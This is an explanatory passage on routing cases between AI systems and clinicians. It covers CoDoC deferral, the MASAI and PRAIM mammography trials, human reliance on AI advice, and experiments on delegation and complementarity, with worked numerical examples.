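Breast screening is a good place to test a router on real cases because programmes handle very large numbers of similar images, and biopsies and years of follow-up eventually show which women had cancer. In the UK and much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, so a router could also save a lot of work. Two figures describe a programme's performance: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

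### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) decides whether to accept an AI's reading of an image or defer to the clinicians' usual process, such as double reading. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023, after a preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC is a small program that works alongside a finished AI without changing it. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that, for each past case, it needs only the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient had the disease. It does not need the images.

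The hospital sets a threshold above which the AI's score counts as a positive reading. It also chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Below the threshold, the AI classifies every image as negative. Deferring to the clinicians on these images finds the cancers that the clinicians would flag but adds their false alarms. Above the threshold, deferring avoids some of the AI's false alarms but misses the cancers that the clinicians would clear. CoDoC estimates this gain and loss at every score and defers wherever the weighted gain is larger than the loss.

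Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past cases, 100 of them cancers, and sets both the threshold and λ to 0.5. The table gives invented numbers for four score ranges.

| AI score | Effect of deferring | Sensitivity | Specificity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Finds 1 cancer, adds 240 false alarms | +1.0 points | −2.4 points | AI |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Finds 6 cancers, adds 20 false alarms | +6.0 | −0.2 | Clinicians |
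| 0.5 to 0.6 | Misses 1 cancer, avoids 160 false alarms | −1.0 | +1.6 | Clinicians |
| 0.9 to 1 | Misses 4 cancers, avoids 10 false alarms | −4.0 | +0.1 | AI |

The AI decides cases with low or high scores, and clinicians decide those in between. When sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally, a missed cancer counts as much as 99 false alarms, because each of the 100 women with cancer accounts for 1/100 of sensitivity, while each of the 9,900 healthy women accounts for 1/9,900 of specificity. Apart from the cost of labour, this delegation rule is the same as the expected-cost rule for deferral, where λ sets the weight given to a miss.

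Real data contain so few cancers that the counts in a narrow range of scores depend largely on chance. Several deferral regions may fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts by letting each case contribute to the estimates at nearby scores. The deferral region begins and ends where the smoothed advantage of deferring crosses zero. This method did about as well as searching the raw data for the best thresholds on large datasets, and better when fewer than 1,000 cases were available.

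CoDoC models the competence of the AI and of the clinical workflow at each AI score. It does not distinguish one radiologist from another, so it would treat Anna and Ben from the earlier example as a single average reader. In the British data, it still improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose decisions it had not learned from. Although it had no information about age, it also deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the AI did worse than the radiologists. The AI's scores evidently reflected age only in part, since CoDoC's specificity for these women remained below the radiologists'.

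### Results for mammograms and chest X-rays

For the British test, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC to 12,169 past cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose between versions. They then applied it to the records of 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
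| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The best-known result is 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, with 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure agrees with the preprint, in which the average number of human readings per case drops from 2.1 to 0.7. The false-positive figure is harder to reconcile with the table, where specificity rises from 96.1% to 96.9%. That reduces the false-positive rate from 3.9% to 3.1%, or by about a fifth.

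The version tuned for sensitivity found more cancers, but its false-positive rate was 4.9%, about a quarter higher than with double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous when double reading's false-positive rate was below 4%.

On American mammograms read by a different AI, CoDoC raised specificity from the single radiologist's 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. Sensitivity was 96.7% for both CoDoC and the radiologist, but the test set had only about 30 cancers, too few to rule out a meaningful difference.

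The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who should get a more expensive sputum test, and the sputum results served as the correct answers. With three of five commercial AI systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, without a significant loss of sensitivity. It sent roughly one case in three or four to a radiologist.

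CoDoC did not improve results with the two most accurate AI systems. To find out why, the researchers allowed it up to ten deferral regions and fitted them to the test cases. This is not a valid test of performance on new cases, but it shows the most that any rule based on the AI's score could achieve. That limit was hardly better than the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a system like CoDoC. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still find cases on which radiologists do better.

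All of these results are retrospective. The researchers combined stored AI scores with decisions that clinicians had already made, so CoDoC affected no patient's care. In a live programme with double reading, radiologists would see only about a third of the cases. The share of cancers among those cases would differ from that in the full caseload, and the radiologists would know that the system had deferred the cases to them. Either change could affect how they read.

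No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have taken place as of October 2026. The nearest test was of a Google mammography AI on its own, without CoDoC. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports running the AI live on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites, without its output influencing care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. A similar shift would misplace CoDoC's deferral region, because the AI's scores define that region.

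### The MASAI trial

Stronger evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that changed how radiologists read real patients' images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The analysis included all but 19 of them.

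In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). Interval cancers include cancers the readers missed, so they are a better measure of harm than the number of cancers found. They also include fast-growing cancers that nobody could have seen at the screening.

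| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was less than 1.2 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the trial met its criterion.

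If double reading would leave 176 interval cancers among 100,000 women, the confidence interval runs from 62 fewer with AI to 32 more, so both benefit and harm are possible. The trial therefore gives good evidence against an increase of 20% or more, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The margin implies a limit of 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, and whether that many would be acceptable in exchange for less work is a value judgment.

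The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

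Screening with AI support detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while the rate of interval cancers differed by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating them would be unnecessary. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to show whether the women benefited.

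Detection rose with AI without many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which doctors recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

According to the expert panel, the reading workload fell by 44%. The design would produce about that reduction if one examination in eight went to two readers and the rest to one, because the average would then be 1.125 readings per examination instead of 2.

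### Routing by case risk and by reader competence

MASAI routed examinations by the AI's estimate of how likely each was to show cancer. It had no estimate of how likely a particular radiologist, or radiologists in general, would be to read the image correctly. CoDoC starts from a similar score but uses past decisions to convert it into a comparison between the AI and the clinicians. MASAI sent the most suspicious images to two radiologists, whereas CoDoC accepts the AI's positive reading of such images without consulting a clinician, because the AI is usually right about them.

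Routing cases by risk can work well even if nobody knows anything about the individual radiologists. Suppose 1,000 women include 100 at high risk, five of whom have cancer, and 900 at low risk, one of whom does. Every radiologist misses 20% of cancers, and a second reader finds half of those. Second readings will find an average of 0.5 missed cancers per 100 images in the high-risk group and about 0.01 in the low-risk group. Each second reading is therefore 45 times as likely to find a missed cancer if the woman is at high risk, even though all the radiologists are equally good.

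A model of the readers would instead be used to select which radiologist should do the second reading. MASAI did not test such assignments, so its success supports risk-based routing much more directly than it supports competence models of people.

MASAI tested triage and detection support together, so its results do not show that triage would be safe without that support. The AI group had far fewer readings than the other group, so triage alone can hardly explain why radiologists found more cancers. More likely, they found more because the program marked suspicious areas or because they looked harder at images with high scores.

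Risk scores also miss some cases where a second reader might help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of an AI model to past Norwegian examinations. The older version, Transpara 1.7, which MASAI also used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half the women with interval cancers would have had a single reader. But two readers had already missed these cancers, so a second reader might not have helped much.

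### The PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study kept double reading and added AI support. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The AI marked 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this label before opening the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

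In the AI group, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the alerts therefore concerned a woman with cancer. The share may be higher, because some women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may turn out to have cancer.

The safety net combines the AI's risk score with the radiologist's answer to flag cases the radiologist may have got wrong. It applies the same threshold to every radiologist, so it does not model individual competence. A competence model could lower the threshold for someone who often misses cancers and raise it for someone who rarely does, which would give both more useful alerts.

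After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts were 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the difference, although the other radiologist may have flagged some of those cancers anyway. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

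PRAIM was not randomised, which makes these comparisons weaker than MASAI's. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists chose to report it with the AI software. Some radiologists used that software to get quickly through the examinations marked normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The group without AI therefore had a larger share of suspicious images.

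Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and whether the AI had marked it as normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this adjustment, the AI group had a higher detection rate than the comparison group (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000) and a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment being right. Several checks gave similar results, but they cannot replace random assignment.

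Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval included zero. PRAIM had no results yet for interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the additional detections prevented later cancers.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations marked normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations marked normal, and these would have been missed. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations just as they did in the study.

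### "Either" and "both" rules

When a person and an AI both read every case, the team needs a rule for disagreements. An "either" rule flags a case if at least one of them flags it, and a "both" rule flags it only if both do. The "either" rule misses a disease only when both members miss it, so its sensitivity is at least as high as the better member's. It also includes every false alarm raised by either member, so its specificity can't exceed the worse member's. Under the "both" rule, specificity is at least as high as the better member's, but sensitivity can't exceed the worse member's.

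In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) measured this trade-off on chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients in Türkiye. Both a commercial AI and one emergency physician with ten years' experience looked for eight findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. CT scans taken within four hours provided the correct answers. The results across all 7,360 judgements were as follows:

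| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed findings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 333 | 181 |
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 468 | 462 |
| Either | 90.0% | 90.0% | 123 | 615 |
| Both | 45.0% | 99.5% | 678 | 28 |

The AI and the physician missed largely different findings. About 10% of findings were missed by both, as would be expected if their misses were independent (0.27 × 0.38).

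Compared with the AI alone, the "either" rule found 210 more abnormalities and raised 434 more false alarms, or about two for each additional finding. That ratio seems good for a collapsed lung, but it depends on how common abnormalities are. In this study, an abnormality was present in about one in six of the cases judged. In a population where one in 100 had an abnormality, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 41 additional false alarms for each additional finding.

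Neither rule uses a competence model, because each treats every finding the same way. The results suggest that a team could do better by treating findings separately. For collapsed lungs, the physician and AI together found 5 more cases than the AI alone, but produced about 23 more false alarms. For masses and nodules, they found 14 more cases with about 25 more false alarms. A hospital could use the "either" rule for findings where the physician adds most and rely on the AI for the rest, if the pattern held for its own staff.

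This study is too narrow to settle that. Only one physician read the images, without the patients' histories, and all the patients had a CT scan, so they were probably not typical of emergency department patients. Damar and Yaman also simulated the rules from independent readings. They could not test a lower threshold for the AI because the software did not record low scores. A more sensitive setting might have found some of the same abnormalities without any work from the physician.

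Breast screening programmes add a second stage to the "either" rule. In Germany, a mammogram goes to a consensus conference if either radiologist flags it, and the conference decides whether to recall the woman. In PRAIM, 11.8% of examinations reached a conference but only 4.2% led to a recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which an AI could also send examinations to the conference. Double reading with the AI as a third reader did better than conventional reading.

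The second stage can also remove correct warnings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied British screening with an AI replacing the second radiologist and an arbitration panel resolving disagreements. Matias and Shetty (2026), in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, estimate from this work that the AI could cut the reading workload by 40%. In the simulated review, however, the panels occasionally overruled the AI when it had flagged cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected.

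## How people act on information about a teammate's competence

A competence model can be right about every case without improving the team's results. When a person makes the final decision, the result depends on reliance, meaning whether the person accepts, checks or overrules the machine's output. People may ignore a correct estimate of competence or give it too much weight, and seeing a machine's answer may change how they judge the case themselves.

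Suppose a nurse and a program each classify 100 patients as urgent or not urgent. Both are right about 70 patients and both are wrong about 5. Only the program is right about 15, and only the nurse is right about 10, so the program scores 85% and the nurse 80%. If the nurse sees the program's answers and has the final say, she has to choose between her answer and the program's only for the 25 patients they disagree about.

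Automation bias would lead her to accept the program's answer for some of the 10 patients she got right. It can also cause inaction, as when a pilot overlooks a hazard because no warning sounded. The opposite error, unwarranted rejection, would lead her to keep her own answer for some of the 15 patients the program got right. People show algorithm aversion when they reject advice because it comes from a program.

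A general warning against either error may only replace it with the other. If the nurse accepts the program's answer in a share f of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she will get 80 + 5f patients right. At f = 60%, that is 83, better than she would do alone but worse than the program. To beat the program, she has to accept its answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If she accepts it for 12 of the 15 patients it is right about and 4 of the 10 it is wrong about, she will get 88 right.

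This calculation assumes that the nurse forms her own view before seeing the program's answer. If she sees the program's answer first, she may never reach the ten correct answers that the program misses.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment the three published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good ratings were high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

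Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared showing these data alone, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The percentages describe ratings of concern, so they can't be converted into a number of missed emergencies.

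The losses were largest on cases that the algorithm struggled with but nurses handled easily on their own. This kind of difference makes complementarity possible, but when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They interpret this as a change in how people assessed the patient, not as laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI.

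The annotations could have exposed some bad predictions. But according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. A less prominent prediction might have had less influence, but the experiment did not test one.

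An average over all patients could hide this harm. If an algorithm gave its most helpful kind of prediction for 90% of patients and its most misleading kind for the rest, average performance would still be about 43% better than without AI, using the middle of each range (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%). Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

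The experiment does not show how often such harm would occur in a hospital, because that depends on how often the algorithm is badly wrong. Most participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The analysis did account for differences in clinical experience.

### A robot that reports its confidence

The nurses saw a prediction about each patient, but not how likely it was to be right. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested what people do when given an estimate of a machine's competence before a task.

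In one experiment, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. They could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive, or they could abandon the mission. Craters ended the mission in failure, and debris sent the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored.

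In some missions, a sentence above the map described the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, this report came from the robot's outcome assessment, which used 100 simulations of its plan. For others, the program picked one of the five levels at random. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove, so that some robots followed the best policy and others made half their moves at random.

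Missions failed significantly less often when participants saw a report based on the robot's assessment than when they saw no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their test statistic and number of missions imply about 0.15. More participants also abandoned missions when they saw a report, which may explain part of the drop in failures.

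Giving up was sometimes the sensible choice. Each mission began with 5 bonus points, and participants lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Participants who let the robot drive the whole way therefore lost more points on average than those who gave up if the robot's chance of failure was above 60%, and those who drove 30 squares by hand lost about as many points as those who gave up.

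Participants did more of the driving themselves when the competence report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "fair" or better. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so a report chosen at random could lead them to take over from a capable robot or rely on a poor one. Like a prediction, a competence estimate can cause over-reliance, so a team should test the estimate's accuracy before showing it to anyone.

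The reports had little effect on trust. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings considerably. A useful report doesn't have to raise trust, since its purpose is to make people rely on the robot more in some missions and less in others.

### People who choose what to delegate

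A person needs to know their own chance of being right as well as the machine's. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied classification tasks on which an AI was more accurate than people. The team beat the AI alone when the AI decided which cases to give to people, but not when people decided which to give to the AI.

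Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor results to people's inability to judge their own competence, which led them to keep the wrong cases. The working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* reports that participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they had received, so algorithm aversion was not the explanation.

How well a team does can depend on whether a person knows which cases to delegate. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of both familiar and unfamiliar cases, while a person is right on 95% of 40 familiar cases and 50% of 60 unfamiliar ones. If she keeps the familiar cases and delegates the rest to the AI, the team will get 86% right. If she can't tell which cases are familiar and keeps 40 at random, the team will get only about 75% right. For the team to match the AI alone, at least two thirds of the cases she keeps must be familiar.

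An AI that can identify the cases it is more likely to get wrong can benefit from delegating them to a person, even one who is less accurate overall. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of its high-confidence cases and 65% of an equal number of low-confidence cases, or 80% overall. If a person who is right on 68% of both kinds took the low-confidence cases, overall accuracy would rise to 81.5%. In the experiment, the AI also benefited from delegating to people who performed poorly.

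People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed a lot since then, so the slowdown may not apply today, but a manager would still be unwise to judge a tool by its users' impressions.

These results favour letting a system with a tested model of both members route cases, as in learning to defer. If people have to choose, a team could show them their own record for each kind of case. Anna, the radiologist in the earlier example, might learn that she often misses tumours in dense tissue. She would still have to recognise such cases and act on that knowledge.

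### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. According to a summary in Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, the combination usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers call an improvement over people alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both people alone and AI alone "synergy", which is the same as complementarity.

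A nurse is right 80% of the time on her own, and a program is right 85% of the time. If she accepts the program's answer in 60% of their disagreements, without knowing when it is right, she will be right 83% of the time. Teams can therefore do worse on average than their better member even when people are neither hostile to AI nor blindly obedient to it.

Whether combining people with AI helped depended on the task and on which member was stronger. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that AI alone did better than the combination on decisions, while combinations did best on creative work such as producing text and images. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both on average. In classifying pictures of birds, for instance, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

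Malone's explanation is that people who are better at the task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The bird result fits this, because accepting a fixed share of the AI's answers at random would have given an accuracy between 73% and 81%. If Malone is right, complementarity in decision-making will become harder to achieve as AI outperforms people on more tasks.

Later work suggests that the design of the experiments matters too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies in the meta-analysis by whether they gave participants practice or feedback on outcomes. It argues that people need such opportunities to learn when to rely on their own judgement. Without feedback, the nurse cannot learn in which kinds of disagreement she is usually right.

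*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that a rule for combining team members' answers generally cannot outperform the better member if it uses only their overall accuracy. A label such as "this AI is 85% accurate" could lead the nurse to accept more of the AI's answers, but it would not help her choose which ones.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

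A person's record of working alone may be a poor guide to how well they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used item response theory to analyse data from 667 people. Their model separately estimates each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI, controlling for task difficulty.

The two abilities turned out to be distinct. In a statistical comparison restated in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), treating them as separate improved a measure of how well a model predicts new data by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

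Suppose two people both have an ability of 0 when working alone, so each has a 50% chance of success on a task with a demand of 0 and a slope of 1. With AI, their abilities rise to 0.5 and 1.5, and their chances on the same task rise to 62% and 82%. A manager who saw only their unaided records would have no reason to prefer either for work with AI. In P(correct | m, x, c, t), access to AI is one of the conditions c, and its effect differs from person to person.

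People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives performed better when working with AI, but not when working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that access to AI brought no benefit at a perspective-taking score of zero, but the 95% interval for that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which includes both considerable harm and considerable benefit. The result is therefore better evidence that the skill matters than that people without it gain nothing.

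Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are improvements over people working alone, which the meta-analysis defines as augmentation. Determining whether the combination also beat the AI alone requires a separate comparison.

### Giving advice that people will accept

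If people ignore good advice, a designer can train the AI to account for their likely response. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) bases its method on a simple model of reliance in which people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's answer with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. An AI that contradicts someone who is confident therefore loses influence on the cases where that person needs help.

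Suppose a person is confident about half the cases and right on 95% of those, but right on only 50% of the rest. One AI is right on 90% of the uncertain cases but agrees with the person on only 60% of the confident ones. If the person therefore accepts its advice on 60% of the uncertain cases, the team is right on 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% of them. A second AI is right on only 80% of the uncertain cases but agrees with the person on 90% of the confident ones. If the person accepts its advice on 90% of the uncertain cases, the team is right on 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% of them.

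Amin and colleagues propose training two models, one to agree with people where people tend to be confident and the other to be right where people tend to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. If the pair agreed with the person on 95% of the confident cases and was right on 90% of the uncertain ones, accuracy on the uncertain cases would rise to 88%.

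The researchers tested this on pictures of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. They estimated people's accuracy and confidence from 4,644 labels for 500 images, then simulated the human decisions. They stopped training the AI models early so that people would still have something to contribute. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
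| Trained only for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, choosing the more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of models gave the best team result, but the pair was 7.5 percentage points more accurate without the simulated person. This design would make sense only if a person had to make the final decision for some reason other than accuracy. The simulation used the same model of reliance that guided the training, so it does not show that real people would respond this way.

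The danger of training an AI to agree with confident people is that it will also agree when they are wrong. In the model this does no harm, because confident people never change their minds. Real experts sometimes do. In the PRAIM study, safety-net alerts led radiologists to recall women who turned out to have cancer. If the system had avoided contradicting them, the radiologists might have trusted it more but found fewer cancers.

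### Withholding advice or asking for a judgement first

A team can withhold advice where it would do more harm than good. To do this well, the team needs three estimates for each kind of case: how often the person is right without advice, after seeing correct advice, and after seeing wrong advice.

Suppose a nurse is right on 95% of routine cases when working alone, 99% with correct advice from an algorithm and 60% with wrong advice. Advice then improves the nurse's accuracy only if the algorithm is right on more than about 90% of these cases, since 99a + 60(1 − a) must be greater than 95, where a is the share it gets right. Suppose that on difficult cases the nurse is right 60% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 35% with wrong advice. Advice then helps if the algorithm is right more than about 45% of the time. An algorithm that is equally accurate on both kinds of case could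 therefore lower the nurse's accuracy on routine cases and raise it on difficult ones.

An experiment like Morey and colleagues' could supply these figures, because it compares people's performance with good advice, bad advice and no advice. But withholding advice can also mislead. Staff who normally see a warning when something is wrong may take a blank display as a sign that the patient is safe, so the display should explain why there is no advice.

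Asking for the person's judgement before showing them the AI's preserves their independent view of the case. It also gives them practice, which may reduce any long-term loss of skill. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a formal argument for this order in safety engineering, where analysts list the ways a system such as a care robot could hurt someone. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an analyst's thinking after they see an AI's incomplete list.

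In Siddique's model, a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the person reviews the AI's list, four effects reduce their ability to find the hazards it missed:

- The AI's way of framing the problem leaves 80% of hazards within reach.
- Checking the AI's list takes up most of the reviewer's effort, which leaves 30% for finding new hazards.
- Self-doubt leads the reviewer to keep only 70% of the findings that the AI did not list.
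- Managers cut the available time to 60%.

The model multiplies these figures, so the reviewer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 8.6%. The final list then contains 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of all hazards, well below the 85% the person would have found alone. The model gives 90% if the person makes a list first and then asks the AI for additions, and 88% if three people and the AI work independently and merge their lists.

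Siddique describes the parameters as illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model assumes that halving the effort halves the number of hazards found, although analysts may find the most obvious ones quickly. It also assumes that reviewers keep everything the AI gets right, and it leaves out the burden of false alarms.

The comparison between ways of working is also uneven. The 68% figure for AI-first review assumes one reviewer, while the 88% figure for person-first review assumes three analysts. With three reviewers, the model gives 73% for AI-first review. The person-first formula leaves out time pressure, although the paper says it applies. If time pressure reduced the person's rate by 15%, as the paper suggests for independent analysis, the result would be 81%, which is less than a person with enough time would find alone. Siddique states that the AI must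 find at least 74% of hazards for AI-first review to match the person, but his formula gives about 84%.

Experiments therefore support asking first better than these numbers do. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong advice when an interface made them think before accepting it. Asking people for their own answer first is one way to make them think. It takes time on every case, so a hospital might reserve it for the kinds of case where wrong advice does the most damage.

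### Competence and shared priorities

People also consider what a teammate is trying to achieve. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people online choose whether to let a simulated drone decide where to search for targets or spend points to control it themselves. The drones differed in how well they coped with bad weather and in how much risk they took.

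Suppose two capable drones differ only in that one is cautious and the other takes risks. Each can search for three targets in clear weather, where it always succeeds, or for five in a thunderstorm, where it succeeds 66% of the time. Under the experiment's formulas, the cautious drone would choose the three targets and the risk-taking drone would choose the five. An operator who urgently needs some result would prefer the cautious drone, even though both are equally competent in each location.

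After the search task, participants decided whether to delegate mapping and firefighting to the same drone. Their decisions depended on their overall trust in the drone and their estimates of its capability and intentions. Xie and colleagues conclude that a single trust rating is not enough to predict whether someone will delegate a new task.

A competence model can estimate how likely a medic is to recognise internal bleeding, but it can't determine whether the medic should treat an injured attacker or an injured victim first, because that decision has no correct answer. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that shares their priorities.

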